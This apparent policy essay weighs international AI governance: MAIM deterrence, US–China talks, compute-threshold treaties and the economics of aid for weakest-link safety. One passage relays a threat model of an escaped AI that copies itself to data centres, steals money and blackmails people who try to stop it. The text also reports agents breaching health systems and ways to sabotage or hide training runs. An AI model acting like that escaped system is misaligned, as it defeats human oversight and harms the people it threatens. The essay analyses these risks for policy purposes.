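Software unusually favours defenders because a finished patch costs almost nothing to copy. A vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people, while the disease spreads by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that biological attackers have a strong advantage for this reason, and point out that many viruses still have no cure. They don't measure the advantage, and earlier detection or faster vaccine production could reduce it. But if vaccinating everyone took a year, many people would still die before it was finished.

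A capable state could help suppress an outbreak at its source, which Barrett counts as a single best effort. It could do so only if the state where the outbreak began reported it promptly and let helpers in, which China did not do at the start of SARS. So even with the best medical defence, every state would still have duties to report and cooperate. That defence would also be a poor reason to exempt any state from the duty to stop criminals from obtaining AI models that can design pathogens.

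There may be no effective defence against loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that copies itself to scattered data centres, steals money to finance more ambitious projects, and blackmails people who try to stop it. They think once one powerful system escapes, people might never regain control. An escaped system might also find and exploit software flaws faster than people could repair them. Strong cyber defences could still make an escape harder or contain a weaker system, so Glasswing and Daybreak may help with this danger too. But Glasswing and Daybreak provide no evidence about how well AI models can defend against a more capable system.

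Hendrycks and colleagues are particularly worried about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems working as researchers design their own successors with no human involvement. Developers can't safely test the later stages, because a failed test could itself be the disaster. Cyber defenders, by contrast, learn from thousands of attacks that do limited damage. Where defenders can't learn from failure, safety depends on preventing the dangerous project from starting, and one state's strength at home can't make up for another state's failure to prevent it.

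### Deterrence and non-proliferation

A few powers might use force to prevent any state from rushing to build superintelligence. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, think these powers can already do so. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that builds it endangers every other state if it loses control of the system, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

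The sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference, such as corrupting a model during training. If that failed, a rival could launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself, since above-ground data centres are vulnerable to missiles, and building one underground might take three to five times as long. They argue that this approach can work "without lengthy treaty negotiations".

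One proposal would limit what terrorists and small pariah states can obtain, because its proponents don't expect threats to deter them. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and track each chip, much as they track enriched uranium. Chips could report their location and switch themselves off in unauthorized countries. Developers would guard their models against theft, and companies would screen users for signs of misuse.

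This plan depends on other states more than it first seems to. One example its proponents give is a company in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and secretly sends them to China. To catch it, inspectors have to visit the site, which requires the Singaporean government's permission or help. Every state that chips pass through would need controls and honest officials. So the plan gives a few powers the right to decide, but it still gives many other states duties, some of them close to universal.

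Deterrence might also fail against a rival power. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government that could destroy a rival's data centre might likewise hesitate because it feared retaliation or couldn't tell a dangerous training run from a commercial one. The threat would be weaker still against a project that needed few chips and left little for spies to find.

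The opposite error is also possible. A state can expect sabotage, in their words, "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the most suspicious rival would decide for all. This is the unilateralist's curse discussed earlier, applied to stopping a project instead of starting one.

The most serious objection is escalation. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, which, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, makes sabotage hard to detect. It also means that a government could blame a rival for an accident and retaliate. They suggest several safeguards:

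- Rivals should make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses.
- They should prefer cyberattacks to bombs, and build large data centres far from cities.
- They should allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

These are sensible, but most require rivals to negotiate and to trust what they learn from each other. The plan can do without a treaty only if the participants accept a greater risk of war.

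### The US–China dialogue

In May 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That aim is close to the idea of two powers policing everyone else.

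The agreement that followed in September was more modest. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

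In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

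By late November, the two governments had announced talks, an incident channel and a principle about military decisions, but no limit on the systems that either could train and no right to inspect the other's projects. Their rivalry over chips also continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

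The incident channel could still prevent some of the misunderstandings that make deterrence dangerous. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that it wasn't an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

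A channel between two governments does little for other countries. VOA also reports that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. The September agreement would not entitle Australia to a warning about such an incident. If the dialogue eventually led to joint limits on dangerous projects, those could protect every country. But other states would still have to keep out projects trying to escape limits they had no part in setting.

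### Who decides and who pays

In Barrett's table, even a single best effort often requires countries to settle what to do and who should pay. With AI, they also have to settle how much risk to take. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control. A few capable governments would be choosing the acceptable risk for people in every country, most of whom have no vote in any of those governments.

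The best reply is that a small coalition can act faster and contain the states with the relevant abilities. On these grounds, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that some problems may be manageable only in small coalitions, while others need nearly everyone. A small group might reasonably run an emergency response under rules that a larger group had approved. This would partly answer the objection about legitimacy, but it would also give up the claim that other states are unnecessary.

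Capable states might also abuse their position. AI Impacts warns that leaders who controlled a superintelligent system could give it values that favoured their own country or political allies. It hopes for a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 even in wars between nuclear powers and states without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on rivalry, since each power would prevent the others from gaining a monopoly. But rivalry protects the United States and China from each other better than it protects Fiji from either of them. If two powers agreed to deny advanced AI to everyone else, it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether they were acting against terrorism or protecting their own advantage.

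Rivals may refuse help even from a sincere supplier. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect China to wait quietly while an American government project seeks a strategic monopoly by building superintelligence, since China would face American dictates if the project succeeded and shared danger if it lost control of its system. China would probably also distrust a project meant to protect everyone, because it couldn't be sure of the developers' intentions or engineering. Early access to cyber models raises a milder form of this problem. CNA reports that Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but vets members of its least restricted tier together with the US government. Anthropic has also reported a US export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign electricity company that depended on such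 a model for its defence could lose access because of a decision in Washington.

How much a country must trust its supplier depends on what it receives. Chinese engineers can check an open-source patch or a published safety method for themselves, so they can benefit from American work without trusting Americans. They can't check a finished AI system that runs on American computers in the same way. Capable states can therefore provide rivals with knowledge and repairs much more easily than with protection they continue to control.

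Who bears the burden is also unsettled. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and others. That pays for finding flaws and helps with fixing them, but volunteers still do much of the repair work on open-source software. Under a policing arrangement, other states could lose access to technology. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the November chip rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Those five countries would bear part of the burden of restraining China, whether or not they had agreed to help.

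## Whether one capability threshold for all can replace differentiated duties

Brazil may object to chip controls that name it, but would have less reason to object to a capability threshold, which names no country. If a treaty required approval to train any AI model using more than 10²⁵ operations, diplomats wouldn't need separate lists of rich and poor states. Only a few states would have much to do for now, but newcomers and companies that moved between member states would face the same rule.

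*Existing Legal Treatment of Developing Countries* (Magraw, 1989) distinguishes three kinds of treaty rule. Differential norms explicitly set easier standards for developing countries, as the Montreal Protocol did. Contextual norms have the same wording for every country, but what they require can depend on a country's circumstances. For example, the World Heritage Convention obliges each state to do all it can "to the utmost of its resources". Absolute norms also have the same wording for every country, but they make no allowance for circumstances. An example is the duty to give immediate notice of a nuclear accident that could harm other countries.

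A limit of 10²⁵ operations is an absolute norm. It burdens the United States more than Malawi only because American companies train larger models, and Malawi would be held to the same limit if one of its companies did the same. This suits a single-actor risk, because a reckless project is just as dangerous in a poor country. Due diligence is a contextual norm, so a poor host state could argue that it had done all it could afford.

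However, vague wording can bring contextual judgements back. Magraw points out that strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities looks absolute, but somebody first has to decide which activities are ultrahazardous, and the answer may depend on the operators' skill and working conditions. A treaty on "dangerous models" would raise the same difficulty. Counting computing operations avoids it, but measures danger only indirectly.

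### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the most detailed recent proposal of this kind, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Scholefield and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which describes the treaty as a proposal to pause AI when safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) find its risks unacceptable.

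Under the treaty, any developer that trained a model using more than a certain amount of computation would come under oversight. If the institutes then found that the model posed an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, member states would have to make sure its development stopped.

Scholefield and colleagues leave the safety institutes to set the threshold, revise it and decide how to count computation. Researchers disagree about whether to include the computation that developers use to run a model or to improve it after its main training. The institutes could also add other measures, such as a model's estimated abilities.

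Above the threshold, public bodies would test each model during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. These bodies could also require a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. Companies that rent out computing power would have to verify their customers' identities and report how much each one uses. To find hidden projects, governments would monitor chip sales, look for data centres by satellite and carry out inspections.

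None of these duties is lighter for poorer states. The treaty would cover civilian and military projects, and its proponents think it needs both the United States and China to be effective. It makes no exception for an international laboratory, whereas Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint laboratory and prohibit it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

States would still have unequal influence over the threshold. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had safety institutes or similar bodies. China had no official one, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. Most countries had none, so they would have no part in setting the threshold unless they built an institute or shared a regional one, which some researchers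 recommend.

The second step is also less uniform than the first, because the institutes would have to judge what risk is unacceptable. Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. A model that passes a test of a dangerous ability isn't necessarily dangerous either, since answering questions about biology, for instance, is much easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. A model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect. An institute may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. If one institute was much more lenient than the rest, developers could have a regulatory haven even with the same threshold everywhere. Scholefield and colleagues don't explain how the institutes would settle a disagreement.

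In a reply to a reader, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that if regulation prevented all unsafe projects, the world wouldn't have to rely on defences against them. This holds for a capability threshold only if no unsafe project stays below it.

### Where to set the threshold

Proposed thresholds for training compute differ by a factor of 10,000. Scholefield and colleagues found that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ operations for an international treaty, Bilge 10²³, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Thresholds in national and European rules have tended to be higher. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with systemic risk. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed would have started at the same level.

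The table shows how long each amount of computation would take at the speed implied by MIRI's estimate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years for 10²⁴ operations.

| Threshold (operations) | Example | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 17 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 10 weeks | 3 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 2 years | 28 hours |
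| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, PauseAI | 20 years | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | Californian bill | 200 years | 4 months |

A university department with 16 chips could exceed the lowest threshold in a weekend, so that threshold would already burden many countries. The highest threshold would burden very few, but it would let developers train any model that took less than four months on 10,000 chips. A single threshold can therefore replace differentiated duties only if some level covers the dangerous projects and exempts nearly everyone else.

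### How many states could host a dangerous developer

The United States and China have most of the world's computing power for AI. The research organisation Epoch AI compiled a database of large groups of chips that work together, and estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China had 15 per cent. In October 2026 it used customs records instead, and its *Geopolitics of AI* reported that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

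Both methods have gaps. The database depends on what owners reveal, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds. Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Still, no plausible correction would put a third country near the top.

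Training is even more concentrated than hardware. In August 2026 the commentator Poleg charted the computation used to train the frontier models in an Epoch AI database, and the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

But a small share of the world's AI computing power can still be a large amount. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total was equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May. If 18 per cent of that was outside the United States and China, other countries had the equivalent of 3.6 million H100s. That would fill 360 data centres of 10,000 chips each, and any one of them could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. The chips are not evenly spread, and most are probably in use for other work. But quite a few countries must already have enough for such a run, and lack only a company with the staff,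 money and desire to attempt it.

Companies also plan much larger sites outside the two leading countries. Epoch AI lists projects in India, South Korea, France, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Reliance Industries' planned data centre in Gujarat, India, would have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. At the speed used in the table, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in just over a day. Epoch AI's figures for planned sites are rough, and companies may delay or cancel the projects.

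Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If that growth continued, a country that kept the same small share would have about 18 times as much computing power after three years. The number of states able to host a training run of a given size would grow quickly even if algorithms never improved.

### What cheaper training does to a fixed threshold

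Algorithms improve, so the same capability takes less computation each year. MIRI's draft treaty cites a threefold yearly fall, but other estimates are as high as sixfold or sixteenfold. The table shows how the computation needed to reach a dangerous capability would fall at each rate, supposing it takes 10²⁶ operations now.

| Yearly fall | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | When the capability drops below a 10²⁵ threshold |
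|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 years | After 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 11 months | After 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² | 2½ weeks | After 10 months |

The money needed would fall as well. At 2025 prices, the 10,000 H100s that could do the original run in four months cost about $300 million. Three years later, a developer could do an equivalent run in the same time with about $11 million of the same chips at the slowest rate, $1.4 million at the middle rate and $75,000 at the fastest. A government could expect to know most of the people capable of a $300 million project, but not most of those capable of a $75,000 one.

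The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Measures of how well a model predicts text leave out much of the improvement from later training, when developers teach the model to solve problems or use tools. Tests of mathematics or programming include those gains, so they tend to give a higher rate. Results also depend on whether researchers follow the leading developers or the ones catching up. A developer that is catching up can copy known methods and train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Part of the computation behind its model is then counted only in another developer's total.

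The choice of models to compare matters too. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 142.0 after training with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Three months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.2 with about an eighth as many. If algorithmic progress explained the whole difference, the computation needed to reach a given score would be falling several thousandfold a year, which is absurd. Most of the difference must come from how the two companies worked, or from errors in the estimates.

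The higher rates may be more relevant than the lower ones for predicting how fast a particular country could catch up, because a newcomer would use every shortcut available. But the calculation assumes that newcomers can learn or rediscover the better methods, some of which leading companies keep secret. Also, a model that matches another on an index may not match it in a dangerous skill.

Even so, the index shows that a fixed compute threshold can sort models badly. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored about 126. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scored 148. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have required approval for GPT-4 but not for the far more capable Kimi K2.5. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5, though it may have taken more than 80 times as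 much computation, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative.

### Lowering the threshold

One remedy is to set the limit well below what a dangerous capability takes today. A limit of 10²³ operations would still cover a capability that now takes 10²⁶ for about six years at the slowest rate, but only two and a half at the fastest. It would also burden many harmless projects in the meantime.

A treaty could instead lower the threshold as the computation needed for a given capability falls. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think regulators may need to revise such thresholds every couple of months. At the fastest rate, the computation needed would fall sixteenfold between annual meetings, but only about 1.6-fold in two months. Few treaties could change that often if every government had to agree each time. The Montreal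 Protocol has a better procedure. If its parties can't reach consensus, they can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed parties. The decision then binds all parties.

Lowering the threshold would keep the rule tied to the same capability, but it would also cover more states. A country with only 100 H100s would need more than 30 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. If its computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 each year and the computation needed fell threefold each year, then three years from now it could reach the same capability with under four weeks of training. This estimate uses the slowest of the three rates. A government that accepted the treaty because the threshold seemed remote could soon have to license and inspect projects in its own country.

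A single threshold spares most states the burden only while dangerous systems are expensive to train. If the threshold continues to cover dangerous systems as costs fall, the burden will become more equal in practice, even though the text stays the same. If it stays where it is, most states will remain free of the burden, but their developers will be able to build dangerous systems legally. Stronger defences could justify keeping the threshold higher for some risks, since a capability that threatens hospitals today might do little harm once they have repaired their software. They would be a poor reason for leniency towards systems that might escape human control.

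Developers in countries that start late may find a falling threshold unfair, because American and Chinese companies trained their early models without such a limit. Magraw considers a similar complaint about pollution, using John Locke's principle that people may take from a common resource if they leave enough for others. On this view, a country that industrialises late can complain if others still pollute more, but not because they did so when there were fewer polluters. An Indian company could likewise accept a limit that OpenAI didn't face in 2023, if OpenAI faces it now.

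### Copies and scattered training

People who can download a dangerous model don't need to train one. Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so anyone with enough chips can run and alter them. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was about 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a slightly smaller gap of three months and about 7 points.

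Individual models show the same pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the lag depends on the task. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Developers may also tune their models to public tests, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The average lag is therefore a poor guide to when an open model could help someone design a pathogen.

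A four-month lag means that people in 190 other states can soon obtain a model almost as good as the best. It doesn't mean that companies there can nearly match the leaders, since many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. A training threshold can prevent this spread only if approval of a large run also covers whether the developer may publish the resulting model. But under a threshold of 10²⁵, Moonshot would have needed no approval for Kimi K2.5. Someone who downloads an open model can also improve it with much less computation than the original developer used. Regulators would have to add the two amounts together, or a slightly altered copy of a very large model would count as a small one.

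Developers can also spread one training run over many small sites. Chips normally sit close together because they exchange data constantly during training. In newer methods, the computers at each site work alone for a while before sharing their results, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. In 2024 Prime Intellect showed that this can work by training INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 machines at a time across three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, far fewer than a frontier run.

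Scattering a training run of 10²⁶ operations across small sites would be a clumsy way to hide it today. A developer would need about 200 sites with 16 H100s each, working without interruption for a year, and slow connections would lengthen the job. After three years of sixfold annual falls in the compute needed, one such site could do an equivalent run in 11 months, and ten could do it in about five weeks if the connections caused no delay. Lower compute requirements therefore do more to help developers hide training than scattering does by itself, though the two work well together.

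Training spread across several states also raises a legal problem. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁴ operations and five states each host a fifth of a run of 4 × 10²⁴. Officials in each state would find only 8 × 10²³ operations in their territory and might conclude that nobody needed approval. A treaty would have to count the whole run, which inspectors can do only if all five states report their part.

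### The duty to know

Even a state with no project near the threshold would have to keep a register of large computing sites, because otherwise its officials might not know when such a project arrived. It would also have to keep one if heavier duties fell on host states.

International lawyers have tended to be sympathetic to states that don't know about harmful activities on their territory. Magraw describes draft articles from the 1980s by the UN's International Law Commission, under which a state would answer for an activity that harmed its neighbours only if the state "knew or had means of knowing" about the activity. The commission's rapporteur, Julio Barboza, explained that this would protect developing countries, which sometimes can't find out everything that happens within their borders. Magraw adds that foreign companies may control an operation day to day without giving the host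 government full information.

That allowance could be reasonable for a polluted river, but in an AI treaty it would reward a government for keeping no records, and a developer looking for a lenient host would prefer such a government. A better rule would make a few duties absolute, such as keeping the register, and apply a contextual standard to how much further officials must investigate. Magraw's example of an absolute norm, immediate notice of a nuclear accident, is also a duty to provide information. Such duties are usually much cheaper than supervising the dangerous activity itself.

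A register of buildings wouldn't be enough, because the people who use the chips may be in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind Epoch AI's database of chip clusters, notes that many of the systems can be used remotely. Epoch AI leaves remote use out of its smuggling estimates because American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China. A host government therefore has to know who rents the chips in its territory and how much computation they rent. This is why the Conditional AI Safety Treaty puts reporting duties on the companies that provide the chips.

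Those companies could do much of the work for small states. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they used the same reporting system everywhere, a ministry in Fiji wouldn't have to design one. New chips also come from few suppliers, so inspectors could compare each state's register with the sellers' records. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

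Inspectors would have good reason to compare states' registers with sellers' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling, and it is visible only when the two countries' figures are compared. A state with no large computing sites could submit an empty register each year, but if sellers' records listed 500 chips delivered there, inspectors would know where to start looking.

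## Whether support and shared benefits can bring every state up to the same duty

Even an empty register takes somebody time to keep, and somebody else has to check it. All the options considered so far leave small and poor states with duties of this kind, such as reporting incidents, admitting inspectors and keeping dangerous projects out. Under differentiated support, other states would pay for this work, so every state could owe the same duty while paying different amounts.

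Whether support and shared benefits can bring a state up to the same duty as others depends on why it falls short. Its government may lack the means to comply. It may have the means but doubt that other states will do their part, and its own effort would be wasted if they didn't. Or it may be better off not complying.

### Why a rich state would pay

When the lowest effort sets the level of safety for everyone, a rich state gains nothing by doing more than the poorest one. Spending more on its own effort helps only if the poorest state's effort also rises, so the rich state has a selfish reason to pay for both.

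Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, give an example in which a rich state has 8.25 units of wealth and a poor state has 1.75. Each spends a whole number of units on the common good, which could be safety, and keeps the rest. Without help, the poor state spends 1 unit, and the rich state matches it. On a scale that rewards both safety and the wealth a state keeps, the rich state scores 19 and the poor state 9.

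Suppose the rich state gives away 3 units. The poor state now has 4.75, and its best choice is to spend 3 of them on safety. The rich state also spends 3. The level of safety rises from 1 to 3, and the scores rise to 27 and 25. The rich state keeps only 2.25 units instead of 7.25, but it is better off because it is much safer.

The model also predicts when a gift is worth making. Let *a* be the share of its wealth that each state would like to spend on safety, and *w* the two states' combined wealth. If the poor state ends up with *x*, it spends *ax* on safety and the rich state has to match this, so the rich state gives up (1 + *a*)*x* of the combined wealth. It is willing to give up *aw*, so it raises the poor state's wealth to *x* = *aw*/(1 + *a*). In the example, *a* is two-thirds, and a rich state would give money only if the poor one had less than 40 per cent of the total. (The restriction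 to whole units makes the gift in the example a little larger than this formula implies.)

Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999) explain in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* that the same gift can achieve nothing when the result depends on the sum of the states' efforts. Suppose a rich state has 60 units and a poor one 48, and each wants to keep as much for itself as the two together spend on cutting pollution. The rich state spends 24 and the poor one 12, which makes 36. If the rich state gives the poor one 6 units, each has 54 and spends 18. The total is still 36, because the rich state has cut its own spending by the 6 units it gave away.

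This result holds only if both states contribute and are equally good at cutting pollution. If the recipient can do the work more cheaply, aid is worthwhile again. Jayaraman and Kanbur's example is the wildlife of the Amazon, which Brazil can preserve and the United States can't. When the outcome depends on a single best effort, they find that a self-interested donor should give no money and instead do the research itself and publish it. One programme can include both kinds of good. A rich country can develop a vaccine for everyone, but how far the disease spreads may then depend on the poor country's immunisation campaign.

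A rich state has less reason to pay for other states' precautions if it can protect itself alone. In Hirshleifer's original story, the residents of a low island each build part of the sea wall, and the lowest part determines whether they all flood. Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a careful resident could wall in their own land. If two people each own half of a square island, this requires a total wall length of five sides of the square instead of four, but the careful owner no longer depends on the careless one. Good cyber defences give a state partial protection of this kind. There may be no such protection against an AI system that has escaped human control, so rich states should have the strongest interest in paying for other states' precautions against that danger.

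### Money or aid in kind

A donor can give a poor government money for safety or supply the safety itself, for instance by sending inspectors. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) compares the two. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, money may leave both states better off if they are equally efficient at producing the good. In the example with 8.25 and 1.75 units, the choice makes no difference. If the rich state spent 3 units directly on the poor state's safety, the poor state would keep its 1.75 units and both scores would be the same as before.

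That example assumes that states want to spend two-thirds of their wealth on safety, which no real government does. The next table applies the same theory to a rich state with 99 units of wealth and a poor state with 1, where each wants to spend a tenth of it on safety.

| Form of aid | Level of safety | Rich state keeps | Poor state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 98.9 | 0.9 |
| Money | 0.9 | 90.0 | 8.2 |
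| Aid in kind | 5.0 | 89.1 | 1.0 |

The poor state spends only a tenth of cash aid on safety, so the rich state gets over five times as much safety by paying for it directly. The poor state would rather have the cash. Both prefer either kind of aid to none, but they may well disagree about which kind to use.

Lei and colleagues tested the theory on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in pairs for 30 rounds. In theory, every pair should have reached a level of 3. Over the last 20 rounds, very unequal pairs averaged 2.77 with aid in kind and 2.46 with money, largely because poor players kept more of the money for themselves. When wealth was divided 6.25 to 3.75, pairs did better with money, averaging 2.42 against 2.20, mainly because they wasted less through poor coordination. Donors could not attach conditions to their gifts, and a game between two students is very different from a treaty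 with 190 members. But the very unequal pairs are more like the United States and Nauru than the other pairs are, and for such states the experiment favours sending inspectors rather than money.

Aid can also make compliance cheaper. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods*, study a game in which players don't know one another's costs, and find that all players benefit when even one player's costs are likely to be lower. Free software for keeping a chip register would lower a state's compliance costs and, unlike cash, couldn't be spent on something else.

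### When a state lacks the means

The smallpox campaign shows that such aid can save donors more than they give. On the figures given earlier, the campaign cost about $300 million, and its benefits repaid that in under three months. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and other protection at home, so within a year it saved more than the $100 million that all outside donors combined had given.

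Even so, donors gave little, and each had a reason to leave the paying to others. Aid is an aggregate effort because it depends on the total given, even when the safety it funds is a weakest-link good. A fund that relies on voluntary gifts will therefore tend to be too small, and agreed shares would work better. Much of the help for smallpox came in kind, including well over a billion doses of vaccine from the Soviet Union.

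Money couldn't remove every obstacle to eradicating smallpox. According to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, a war in which the World Health Organization (WHO) had no authority to intervene. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty with a data centre in rebel-held territory.

After smallpox was eradicated, governments tried to give every state the same basic duties for other diseases. The revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, require each state to have core capacities, including the ability to detect, assess and report outbreaks. The standard was no lower for poor states. All states had until June 2012 to meet it, with a possible extension to 2014 and, in exceptional cases, another to 2016.

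Most states missed the first two deadlines. By late 2014, only 64 of the 196 parties had told WHO that they had the core capacities, while 81 had asked for the second extension and 48 had not reported their status. That year Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which lacked much of the required capacity. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people. In the early 2020s, states' annual self-assessments still averaged only about two-thirds of the full score.

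The regulations require states to help one another, but only "to the extent possible", and set no amounts. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed about $10 billion a year in additional outside funding to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up that year, raised about $2 billion in its first years. The record of the regulations shows that most states can fall short of a common duty for many years when it comes with a deadline and a vague promise of help. It doesn't show that well-funded support fails, because nobody has tried it on the scale required.

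Capacity on paper may also be a poor predictor of performance. The United States and the United Kingdom ranked first and second in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, and both had high death tolls from COVID-19 soon afterwards. An AI treaty would need to check whether a regulator can find and stop a prohibited training run, as well as whether it has an office and a budget.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, gives every party duties to prevent and watch for outbreaks. Early drafts listed common but differentiated responsibilities among the principles, but the final text leaves them out. The duties still allow for differences between states, which are to strengthen prevention progressively and with regard to their national capacities. A contextual norm like this, which asks for more or less depending on a state's capacity, is a poor model for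 a treaty on single-actor risks.

The special treatment for developing countries consists mostly of support and benefits. A mechanism shared with the health regulations is meant to coordinate funding, but the agreement does not set what states must contribute. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce, at least half of it as a donation. WHO would distribute these according to risk and need. The agreement cannot open for signature until states adopt an annex on how they will share pathogens and the benefits from them, so even the common duties cannot take effect without a deal on benefits.

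### When states doubt one another

A government that can afford to comply may still hesitate if its effort would be useful only when every other government complied too. Brooks sets out a simple game from a textbook in which two players can each pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 if both do, for a net gain of 1. A player who contributes alone loses 1, so contributing is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 50 per cent likely to contribute.

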